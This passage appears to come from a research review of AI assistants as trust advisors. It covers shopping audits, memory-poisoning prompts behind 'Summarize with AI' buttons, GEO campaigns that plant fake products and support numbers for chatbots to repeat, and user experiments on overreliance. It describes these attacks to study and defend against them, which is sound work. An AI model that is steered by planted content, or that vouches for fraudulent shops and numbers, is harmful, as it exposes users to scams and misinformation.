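A new seller gets its first link from one of a few "TrustRoots," which the design assumes are honest, and pays a nonrefundable fee equal to the trust it receives. A fraudster therefore has to spend $10 for the chance to steal $10. The TrustRoots resemble EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers, and a corrupt TrustRoot could give fraudsters links they had not really paid for.

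Malicious buyers also destroy trust between honest agents by making bad reports. AgentValve limits this damage by capping the length of a chain. With a cap of ten links, for example, a buyer who has paid honest sellers $1 can destroy at most $9 of that trust.

The cap would also block many honest purchases, at least at first. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026 and tried 100 payments between randomly chosen agents. Even with chains of up to ten links and payments split among several chains, only half went through. For 44 of the 100, the network did not have enough trust to carry the payment by any route. In denser artificial networks, nearly all payments succeeded. A payment over a single link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in Ethereum fees, which is roughly three times as much as an ordinary transfer and a lot for an agent selling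 answers at a few cents each.

The limit caps losses at any one moment, but losses can still add up over time. A seller who completes ten $5 jobs for the same buyer earns $50 of direct trust and can then cheat that buyer of $50. If buyers do not notice a fraud before the deadline, the room under the limit becomes available again and the seller can repeat the fraud. A longer deadline gives buyers more time to notice, but it also ties up trust needed for honest payments.

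Separate limits add up when many agents follow the same advice. If an advisor sends 100,000 agents to one seller and each makes a satisfactory $10 purchase, the seller earns $1 million honestly and can then take another $1 million without exceeding any agent's limit. A shared limit would contain the loss better. If all those payments had to pass through a single link worth $10,000, at most $10,000 could be at risk at a time, however many agents relied on the advisor.

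## Audits and incident reports from deployed assistants

In a simulated market, researchers can count every deal, including the ones that go well. With deployed assistants, nobody outside the companies that run them can do this. Outsiders can either audit an assistant, by asking it a list of questions and checking the answers, or collect incidents that somebody happened to notice.

### How often assistants show risky shops

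In September 2026, a company called Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity (an AI search service) the same questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. It asked where to buy each brand, who else sold it and which regional sites it had. The Verge reported the results in November. Antipov (2026) adds in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that Podqi collected 6,795 answers over two rounds.

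Podqi found risky shops in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. It called a shop risky if it impersonated a brand, seemed to sell counterfeits or used an abandoned web address, which may be harmless now but can be taken over later by a fraudster. These figures include answers that mentioned a risky shop only to warn about it. But Landymore reported that only 9% of the risky answers gave a warning and 57% recommended the shop, so about one in 20 of all the answers recommended a risky shop.

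ChatGPT warned the shopper in 24% of its risky answers, more than Gemini or Perplexity did. If each assistant supplied a third of these answers, Gemini and Perplexity together warned the shopper in about 3% of theirs.

How often the assistants recommended risky shops also depended on the question. Questions about international delivery and regional sites produced risky shops 16% of the time, and the assistants sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. Perplexity named an unrelated site as the official shop of Stüssy, a clothing brand, and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. Risky shops came up about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones. Podqi would therefore have found a lower rate if it had asked only where to buy Lululemon, and probably a higher one if it had asked only about small brands' regional sites.

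Podqi sells brands protection against counterfeits, so alarming results are good for its business. Its figures may still be right, but they would be more convincing if someone else repeated the test with questions from real shoppers. The figures may also become outdated quickly. The share of risky answers fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds, both in September. The operators may have fixed something, or the search results may have changed. Press accounts name the services but not the models behind them, and OpenAI and Google have released newer models since.

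Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports a much higher failure rate than Podqi's 9%. Nine models acting as Christmas shopping agents bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 runs. Claude Opus never did, so if every model made the same number of runs, the other eight bought the fake about 42% of the time. Podqi's 57% is the closer comparison, because Manic measured how often agents bought a fake that the testers had prepared, while Podqi's 9% also covers questions for which no risky shop turned up.

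A service can also do badly in one audit and well in another. *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* reports that the British consumer group Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights, and that several gave inaccurate and unclear answers. Perplexity scored highest in that test, but it was the worst of the three services in Podqi's audit. When reporters asked about Podqi's findings, Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests. Both results can be right, because explaining a refund rule is a different task from finding the real Stüssy shop.

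### Attempts to plant a recommendation

An incident report may show that somebody tried to manipulate an assistant, that the assistant's answers changed, or that a user lost something as a result. News stories often don't distinguish between these.

Microsoft has documented attempts at memory poisoning by ordinary businesses. A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a prewritten prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The user may have forgotten the click by the time it affects an answer. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 of these prompts in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one company sold security products.

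A button on a popular page offers the same instruction to every visitor, and free software makes the buttons easy to add. Microsoft's researchers also worry that an assistant that has learned to trust a site might extend that trust to comments strangers post there.

Microsoft did not report how many people clicked or whether any assistant gave worse advice afterwards. Its researchers found that the prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported tricks no longer worked on Microsoft's Copilot. Their story of a finance chief who signs a bad contract after such a click is hypothetical. Yet the OECD's incident database lists the finding as harm that has already happened. The entry, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, also gives the number of companies as "over 50," apparently confusing companies with prompts. An AI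 system wrote the entry, and an assistant that later retrieves it may repeat the mistake.

Political groups have tried to influence assistants too. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published a hundred reports, totaling more than half a million words, in nine days. An advertising firm built the site, apparently to get chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments, and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. The volume and the fee are good evidence of effort, but they don't show that any chatbot's answers changed.

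### Answers that changed

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain wrote a post on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, with Germain in first place. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the invented ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Futurism's *ChatGPT Caught Recommending Scam Products* cites the stunt as a sign that people can easily manipulate leading models. This case was unusually easy because nobody else had written about the subject, so no other page contradicted the post.

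For its annual consumer-rights broadcast on March 15, 2026, Chinese state broadcaster CCTV had an industry insider invent a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" among its features. The insider used generative engine optimization (GEO) software, which anyone could buy online, to write and publish more than a dozen promotional articles, including reviews from made-up customers and experts. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that two mainstream AI models were recommending the wristband within hours. *AI Poisoning* (China Media Project, 2026) reports that several platforms recommended it three days later.

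Nobody could buy the Apollo-9 used in this demonstration, but the demonstration also exposed a real trade in GEO services. A three-month subscription cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765), and one provider claimed more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a top-three place on any AI platform. If each user reached is worth $2.50 to a fraudster, as in the earlier example, the cheapest subscription pays for itself after 208 users. Some of those clients presumably had honest products. The founder of one GEO firm told CCTV that every business engages in AI poisoning but hopes its rivals won't.

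Companies now also buy generative engine optimization (GEO) to influence investors. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) quotes a GEO executive who described listed companies, their public relations firms and GEO vendors meeting before an earnings release to plan the answers AI models will give about it. The vendors charge about 50,000 yuan a quarter and promise that 80% to 90% of investors who ask will see the prepared version, a sales claim that clients would find hard to check.

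Marketing firms have run similar experiments outside China. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) reports that the agency Fractl got models to recommend an invented company in up to 100% of test runs, a figure that describes the worst result. In the same experiment, about half of the suggested brands changed when the testers repeated a question.

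Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a harder test, because the invented brand had an official FAQ. The tester also published a fake investigation of the brand on Medium, where anyone can post. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode relied on the Medium article over the official FAQ and repeated its false details about the founder and location. Another assistant repeated no falsehoods but also never used the brand's own site, which limits its usefulness to someone asking about a new company. Ahrefs has a commercial interest in the warning because it sells tools to marketers.

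According to the personal blog aritang, a video creator repeated the Apollo-9 hoax with a different fake product the day after the broadcast, and it worked again. Assistants later correctly identified the Apollo-9 as a fake, but only because news coverage of the hoax had crowded out the planted articles, not because their judgment had improved.

### People who lost money

The cloned shops that National Trading Standards warned about are the best-documented case of real fraud. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) explains that Russell & Bromley was an attractive name to copy because customers kept looking for it after the company went into administration in January 2026, the retailer Next absorbed it, and its official website closed. Ask Silver, the scam-checking service, found clones of its site in ChatGPT's shopping results, some offering discounts of up to 80%. The service also found clones of Dunelm,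 a home furnishings chain that still has an official site, so the lack of a genuine site helps fraudsters but isn't necessary.

Neither organization has published how many visitors paid or how many of those who paid came from an assistant. Some victims probably arrived through ordinary search or social media.

Fake telephone numbers are harder for users to spot than fake shops, because a number has no design or web address to check. In September 2026, the Israeli security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz described a campaign they called Dark Sourcery. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that the attackers publish thousands of posts a day, many on government and university websites, containing false support numbers. An assistant may then give one of these numbers to someone who asks how to cancel a flight. The person who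 answers the call sounds professional and offers real help, but charges far more than the official price.

The researchers have found active attacks on 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Airbnb and Wells Fargo, but the number of people who called is unknown. Some callers may never realize they overpaid. The attackers' posts also benefit from the reputation of the universities that host them. Deleting a post may not be enough, because assistants can still draw on archived copies.

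Reports that trace one person's loss back to an AI answer are rare. *AI被投毒案例是怎么回事* (老李看消费, 2026), a post on a Chinese consumer blog, describes a man in Zhengzhou who asked an AI model about repairing a washing machine and received a fake service number. The repairman spent four minutes pretending to fix the machine and charged 240 yuan, about $35. One blog post is weak evidence, but it suggests why such cases seldom come to light. Few people would go to the police over $35, and fewer still would mention where they got the number.

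### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It published around 3.6 million articles in 2024 but had very few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that the articles were intended for AI models. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots were repeating the network's false claims and concluded that the network was deliberately trying to influence them. It cited a speech in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist, who said that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. Dougan's remark shows that at least one propagandist had this idea, but not that the network's operators were acting on it.

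Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested the theory in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and got very different figures. Newer models have replaced the ones tested in both studies.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbots** | Ten, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 |
| **Questions** | 15 false claims from the network, each put in three ways | 13 questions |
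| **Answers repeating a false claim** | 33% | 5% |
| **Answers citing the network** | 12% | 8% |

The two studies found similar rates of chatbots citing the network but very different rates of chatbots repeating its claims. Much of that difference probably comes from how the questions were worded. NewsGuard asked about each claim once neutrally, once in a way that assumed it was true, and once as somebody trying to produce propaganda, so two-thirds of its questions pushed the chatbot toward the falsehood. This is a reasonable way to test whether a chatbot can resist pressure, but it overstates how often a curious reader would get a false answer. Alyukov and colleagues also complain that NewsGuard did not share its full list of questions, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. Like Podqi, NewsGuard has a commercial interest, because it sells AI companies data on false claims.

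Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, topics with few reliable pages. In their test, chatbots cited the network mostly when asked about narrow claims that few other outlets had covered, and often added that the claims were disputed. If they are right, fact-checkers and news organizations could fix much of the problem by writing about those claims, whereas if NewsGuard is right, operators need to find and block the network's sites, including new ones.

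The two explanations are compatible, though. Germain's hot-dog title spread because he had made up the subject and no other source covered it. A propagandist can do the same by inventing an event that no honest outlet has had reason to mention. A stronger test of deliberate seeding would check whether chatbots' answers about well-covered subjects changed after the network flooded the web with articles on them. Neither study did this. So far, there is good evidence that the network reaches chatbots, but only thin evidence that its enormous volume changes what they say about familiar subjects.

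### Failed attacks and ordinary search

Journalists don't report on the blog posts that ChatGPT ignored, so incident reports can't show how often attacks succeed. Twenty reported successes could come from 25 attempts or from 25,000, a success rate of 80% or 0.08%. Laboratory studies such as SearchGEO and FORGE can give a rate because the researchers also counted failed attempts. GEO vendors may know their own rates, but they have a strong incentive to exaggerate them. Cost is the only term in the earlier inequality for when an attack is profitable that the incident reports can supply with any confidence.

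Trends are hard to read for the same reason. Stark (2026), in *AI chatbots might direct you to ghost store scams*, reports a warning from Norton, which sells protection against malicious content, that such content served to chatbots has risen by 54%. Some of the rise could reflect people using chatbots more, in which case the risk per question might not have changed.

It is also unclear whether these users would have been safer with a search engine. Stark thinks so, because a fake shop in a search engine has to compete with the real one and usually loses, whereas a chatbot may accept a site based on its content alone. That argument doesn't apply to a shop like Russell & Bromley, which no longer has a site for a fake to compete with. In Stark's informal tests, one of Norton's example queries did not reproduce the fake shop, but repeated attempts turned up at least one shop that looked fake.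 Similar Google searches did not show quite the same pages, although a search without a location did at first. Tom's Guide's *I used ChatGPT to shop online*, by a reporter who reached a fake store through ChatGPT, lists finding a shop only through AI as a warning sign, which would be good advice if search engines reliably left such shops out.

A fair comparison would put the same questions to the assistant and the search engine on the same day and from the same place. The result would still depend on what was counted. If each of ten search results independently had a 1% chance of being a risky shop, 9.6% of result pages would contain at least one, slightly more than the share of risky answers in Podqi's audit. But an assistant that names two shops and calls one of them official leaves the shopper much less to decide than a page of ten links does. The important number is how many people pay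 a fraudster, and only an experiment that follows users to the checkout could measure it.

### When the operator has something to sell

The company that runs an AI assistant can bias its advice without outside interference. On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in ChatGPT in the United States, for users of the free plan and the cheapest subscription. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. It also ruled out ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. A few weeks later, Anthropic announced that Claude would stay free of ads.

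If OpenAI keeps its promise, the ads are much less of a problem than the fees that borrowers pay to credit rating agencies, because advertisers buy only the space beside the verdict. But users can't check whether OpenAI is keeping it. The company has already had to explain that a suggestion in ChatGPT to shop at Target was not an ad. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, points out on its blog, *Our Latest Thoughts and Innovations*, that ChatGPT's algorithm changed 46 days before the advertising announcement. Operators change their systems all the time, so the timing doesn't prove a connection, but it does show the kind of suspicion that an advisor invites once it sells advertising.

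Researchers could test whether ads influence an assistant's recommendations much as economists compared Moody's with S&P. Ads will reach different countries and subscription plans at different times, so an auditor could ask the same shopping questions before and after the ads arrive and see whether advertisers' products move up. The test would work best if the auditor knew who had bought ads and when, which OpenAI could publish.

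Commissions create a less visible conflict. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on each sale. OpenAI stated that products sold this way would get no preference. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT would take into account whether they offered the feature when choosing among them. This may well be convenient for shoppers, who can pay without leaving the chat, but it also gives merchants that pay OpenAI an advantage over those that don't. OpenAI later scaled the feature back.

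Some assistants belong to retailers. Fortune (2025) carried a comparison in which reporters asked Amazon's Rufus, Walmart's Sparky, ChatGPT and other assistants what to buy their mother for Christmas. The top suggestion was a bathrobe, and Sparky's was pink with "Mama Bear" on it. Shoppers don't expect Walmart's assistant to send them to Target, so they can allow for its commercial interest more easily than for one they can't see.

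Advertising could also weaken an operator's motive to keep fraudsters out. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had internally estimated that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. Recommending a fraudulent shop can damage an operator's reputation and drive away customers whether it sells subscriptions or ads, but if it sells ads, the shop may also be paying it.

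Chinese officials are worried about hidden promotion that outside businesses place in AI assistants' answers. OECD's *AI-Generated Content Embeds Undisclosed Ads and Exposes Personal Data in China* (2025) describes businesses that paid generative engine optimization (GEO) firms to get unlabeled promotional material into those answers. The assistant's operator earns nothing from this, so it has a stronger interest in stopping it than in policing its own ads.

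### Who has to fix a false answer

The Dark Sourcery researchers reported the false numbers to Google and OpenAI. Globes reports that Google called misleading AI answers "out of scope" for its security bug bounty program, and OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because answers vary from one query to the next. Some of the impersonated companies also declined to act because nobody had broken into their systems.

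Google's refusal to pay a reward doesn't mean that it ignores spam in its results, since programs of this kind pay for software flaws. OpenAI's reason is harder to defend for a product with so many users. Suppose a false number appears in 5% of answers about an airline. An engineer who asks ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it, but if 100,000 customers ask once each, about 5,000 of them will receive it. Such a fault has to be judged by how often it occurs, because attempts to reproduce it on request will often fail.

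Companies respond better when the problem fits a category they already handle. Microsoft treats memory poisoning as a security matter. It filters known attack patterns in Copilot, separates the user's instructions from outside content and lets users view and delete stored memories. After Podqi's audit, Google and OpenAI said they were still improving their protection against deceptive sites.

The Chinese companies' first replies to the CCTV broadcast were more defensive. ByteDance said that its chatbot Doubao was unaffected, and Alibaba said that GEO did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Even if true, Alibaba's statement may offer little reassurance, because the attack can change the pages a model reads without affecting its reasoning. By August, according to Caixin Global, Alibaba was testing a fact-checking feature in Qwen, and Tencent had several layers of filters in its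 assistant Yuanbao.

China had no specific rules for GEO at the time of the broadcast, and Chinese lawyers disagree about whether existing law is enough. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, from a network of advertising lawyers, argues that laws on false advertising, unfair competition and consumer rights already cover invented reviews and manipulated rankings. Zhao Binghao, a law professor quoted by Caixin Global, says lawmakers wrote those laws for traditional media, leaving unsettled what counts as GEO abuse, how to penalize it and who is responsible. Zhao wants the parties to share responsibility.

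Regulators have begun to act. In September 2026, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that authorities had removed 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against more than 49,000 accounts. But that campaign also covered violent material, impersonation and harm to children, so the totals don't show how much of it concerned GEO. IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) reports that Shenzhen's market regulator fined a small GEO provider 50,000 yuan for working out what AI models accept and mass-producing false rankings to match. That is about what the vendors in Caixin Global's report charge one client for one quarter. The fine supports the view that existing law can be applied to the vendor, but it does not settle whether the operator of the assistant owes anything to a user who believed the rankings.

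Song Xiangqing, of a Chinese trade association, has proposed an official "white list" of trusted sources. It would keep out many newly planted pages, but not the posts that the attackers in Dark Sourcery put on university sites. It would also give whoever keeps the list great power, much like that of EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers. China Media Project, which studies the country's media, accepts that GEO can hurt consumers but argues that Beijing's alarm about "poisoning" also helps it justify tighter political control over what chatbots say. Whoever keeps the list could exclude inconvenient newspapers as easily as pages about invented wristbands, and users would see no difference between the two omissions.

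## Experiments and surveys on how people use AI verdicts

A false support phone number harms only the people who believe it and call. Audits can count an assistant's wrong answers, but finding out how many people accept those answers requires surveys, browsing records and experiments on users.

### How many people ask, and how many check

In 2026, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its annual study of where people get their news. According to the University of Oxford, 10% used AI chatbots for news every week, up from 7% the year before. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 33% of those who used chatbots for news, or about 3% of everyone surveyed, used them to check whether a source was reliable.

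Using chatbots to check sources was especially common in places with little press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey, and in places where people distrust the news, such as Hungary and Romania. People there have good reason to want an outside opinion, but they may have fewer ways to tell whether the chatbot is right.

The survey doesn't cover people who ask about shops or suspicious messages, or people who receive an AI verdict without asking for one. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 Google queries in seven countries to see when Google showed an AI-written summary. It showed one for 51% of health queries and 5% of shopping queries. Full questions produced a summary 49% of the time, compared with 4% for searches aimed at a particular website. Google has changed its search engine since then, so these shares may be different now.

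People rarely seem to open the sources behind an AI answer. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

That figure may understate how often people check the answers that matter to them. Pew counted every kind of search, including many for facts that need no checking, such as the height of a mountain. People may also open more links from a chatbot's answer about the news than from a summary they didn't request.

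Use is also concentrated on a few assistants. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey of six countries, found that 34% of people used some generative AI system every week and 22% used ChatGPT, so about two-thirds of weekly users used the same product. Trust was also concentrated among the big brands. Many people therefore rely on one advisor, which is the first condition for a single point of failure, although most of them were asking about something other than whom to trust.

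On the social network X, people can publicly ask for a verdict by tagging Grok, xAI's assistant, in a reply. The researchers Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand collected about 1.7 million English-language requests to Grok or Perplexity's account on X to check a post, made between February and September 2025. When both assistants rated the same post, they agreed 53% of the time and gave opposite verdicts 14% of the time. A second opinion would therefore sometimes have exposed an error, but few users ask for one.

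A mistake in a public verdict can reach more people than one in a private chat, because everyone who reads the thread can see it. Other users can also object to the mistake, which they can't do when ChatGPT vouches for a cloned shop in a private conversation.

### Four things that researchers measure

"Trust in AI" can refer to an attitude or to behavior, and the difference matters when comparing experiments. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes trust, an attitude toward a system, from reliance, which is what people observably do with its advice. Someone may distrust an assistant and still rely on it because no one else is available.

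The opposite of overreliance is underreliance, which means rejecting right advice. How often people follow an advisor is not enough alone to measure either. Suppose an advisor judges 100 shops and gets 10 wrong, and two shoppers each follow 90 of its verdicts and reject the other 10. A shopper who picks the 10 at random will judge 82 shops correctly on average, while one who rejects exactly the 10 wrong verdicts will judge all 100 correctly.

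To separate these cases, researchers have to know which advice was wrong, and it helps to record what people thought before they saw it. Most of the experiments in the review used a sequential procedure, in which people typically answer, see the advice, and answer again. Comparing the two answers shows how often the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Loss of skill is a change over time in what people can do without the assistant. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose testing people periodically with the AI switched off. Their measure is

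(later score without AI − earlier score without AI) / time between the tests

A negative result means that people are getting worse at working without AI. Di Santi and Florida tried the measure only in a computer simulation, so their results don't show whether real users lose skill.

### Links make answers look better

Li and Aral tested what raises or lowers trust in AI answers by showing 4,927 American adults the answers to nine questions, such as whether more gun control would lead to less crime. The answers came from Google's 2024 AI summaries, and Google has since replaced the models behind them. Some participants were told that AI had written the answers, while others saw the same text presented as ordinary search results. Different groups also saw links, colored highlighting that marked how certain the AI was, or other additions.

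Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on a 7-point scale. The table shows how the average rating changed.

| Change | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| **Presenting the text as ordinary search instead of AI** | +0.04 |
| **Adding links to the AI answer** | +0.09 |
| **Replacing one good link with a bad one** | No clear effect |
| **Highlighting how certain the AI is** | −0.16 |
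| **Explaining how AI search works** | No clear effect |
| **Showing that few users found the answer helpful, instead of many** | −0.21 |

These effects are small. Adding links raised ratings by about 1.5% of the rating scale's range. The gap between AI and ordinary search was even smaller, and it was the only result whose statistical significance changed when Li and Aral checked it with another method. The experiment doesn't establish that people are wary of AI answers, though participants were somewhat more willing to share the text with a friend when they thought it came from ordinary search.

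The result for bad links is more useful but narrow, because Li and Aral changed only one link per answer. The new link was broken for five questions and led to an irrelevant page for two. Participants who received the bad link gave about the same ratings as those who didn't. They might have been more suspicious of an answer whose sources were all invented.

Most participants probably never opened the bad link, since the group with links made about one extra click for every three questions and spent six seconds longer on each question. Li and Aral also found that people who trusted an answer more spent less time on it, but only by about one second per point of trust, out of roughly 50 seconds.

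A link therefore seems to increase trust partly just by being there. If an assistant recommends a shop and cites three reviews that the shop's owner wrote, the links may reassure a shopper who never reads them. Li and Aral caution that results for product searches could differ from those for questions about public affairs, and nobody in their experiment had money at stake.

### When the fact-checker is wrong

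DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested whether AI fact checks help people believe true headlines and not false ones, which an experiment on trust alone doesn't show. The study had 2,159 American participants and used 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines. Others also saw fact checks by ChatGPT 3.5, could choose whether to see them, or saw fact checks written by people. OpenAI has long since replaced ChatGPT 3.5.

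The researchers measured discernment, the ability to tell true from false, as the share of true headlines a person believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Human fact checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points, but ChatGPT's did not improve it. Discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who had to see ChatGPT's fact checks, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and almost unchanged among people who could choose whether to see them.

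ChatGPT's verdicts explain much of this result.

| | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 true headlines** | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| **20 false headlines** | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT labeled 21 headlines correctly, one more than a person would by calling every headline false. When it wrongly labeled a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by about 9 points. It was unsure about only two false headlines, so the increase could have come from something peculiar to those stories.

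People who chose to see a fact check were also 29 points more likely to believe a headline that ChatGPT had correctly labeled false. They may have chosen to check headlines they already found plausible, so the difference doesn't mean that the fact check persuaded them the headline was true.

The comparison with human fact checks shows that a good fact-checker beats a poor one, but it is weaker evidence on whether people respond badly to AI because it is AI. Renault, Mosleh and Rand also ran an experiment in which 1,592 Americans saw fact checks from the newer assistants on X. Belief accuracy improved about as much as in earlier studies of professional fact-checking, but Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to the fact checks when they knew that Grok had written them.

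### Right and wrong advice on the same puzzles

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) controlled the quality of the advice in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

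Participants with an assistant could choose whether to consult GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, people without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. With the assistant available, they solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it about half the time, and when they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. Average confidence was 77 out of 100 with the assistant and 65 without it, even though about half of the advice was wrong.

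The 80% figure overstates how much harm the advice did. Over half of the answers were wrong even without an assistant, so some people counted as following the wrong advice would have given the same answer anyway. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure because it compares groups that differed only by chance. That 14-point fall is an average that includes people who never opened the chat. If the assistant made no difference to them, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points among those who consulted it.

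In this experiment, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often.

Scammers tend to rush their victims, so time pressure is relevant to fraud. In the second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the assistant, they solved 33%. Those who used the assistant at least twice solved 71% when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. Participants chose how often to use it, so frequent users may have been worse at puzzles to begin with, but the gap between their results with right and wrong advice is too large for that to explain.

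In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been correct. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They still did worse when the assistant was wrong (46% correct) than when they had no assistant (64%). Because the same participants received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

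These puzzles are an imperfect stand-in for trust judgments. A person can check the price of the ball with simple arithmetic, but a shopper has no equally sure way to check an unfamiliar site. On the other hand, people may think harder before sending $80 to a stranger than before answering a puzzle for 20 cents.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A shopper who can't tell whether a site is genuine is often safest closing the page. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, examined whether AI makes people less likely to hold back when they are unsure. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer.

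The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. They reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got the same questions right, although all three failed on the hardest one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

The table shows how often people declined to answer. In the rows with money at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

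| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI on request** | 36% | 6% |
| **AI on request, repeated with prepared answers** | 44% | 3% |
| **AI on request, with confidence ratings** | 17% | 1% |
| **The same, with money at stake** | 21% | 2% |
| **AI on request, without confidence ratings** | 32% | 2% |
| **The same, with reminders of the money at stake** | 41% | 8% |
| **AI shown automatically** | 35% | 1% |
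| **The same, with money at stake** | 39% | 7% |

In the experiment that recorded confidence, with no money at stake, people with AI were right 10% of the time, compared with 28% for people without it. Yet people with AI had an average confidence of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it. Putting money at stake made participants with AI consult it a little less and answer more accurately, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

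Every participant who had AI received bad advice, so the experiments show the effect of having advice, but not whether people hold back less because the advice is wrong. Good advice would probably have the same effect. Answering may also have been a reasonable choice. With 10 cents to gain or lose, it pays to answer if the chance of being right is above 50%, and someone who knows that assistants are usually accurate could expect to beat that. Participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail.

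A fraudster creates the same situation by adjusting a fake shop until an advisor approves it. Shoppers' past experience of good advice then makes them more confident and less likely to walk away. The film questions model targeted deception fairly well, although they were an artificial way to measure an assistant's typical accuracy.

### Do people get worse on their own?

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that AI might weaken people's ability to judge sources. The study followed 67 people for a month. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o with Google search and had instructions to persuade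 people of the right answer.

People were on average 21 percentage points more accurate when they used the chatbot. On the new items that followed, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the decline was on fake items, and people recognized real ones about as well as before.

Each session also began with a test that people took before using the chatbot. Accuracy on that test was only 6.8 points lower in week 4, and the true change could plausibly be anything from a 15-point fall to a 2-point rise. Di Santi and Florida's measure would give a loss of 3.8 points a week on the tests after AI use and 1.7 points a week on the tests before it. A lasting loss of skill should show up on both tests. The larger fall on the tests after AI use suggests a more temporary cause, such as people making less effort once the chatbot is gone.

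The study had no control group that took the same tests without AI, so it can't show how much of the decline in week 4 was due to the chatbot. People might have done worse because they were bored with a task they had already done twice.

The study used only 49 news items, and each person judged four new ones at a time. If the fakes in week 4 happened to be more convincing, accuracy would have fallen even if no one had used AI. The statistical tests adjusted for differences between people but not for differences between items.

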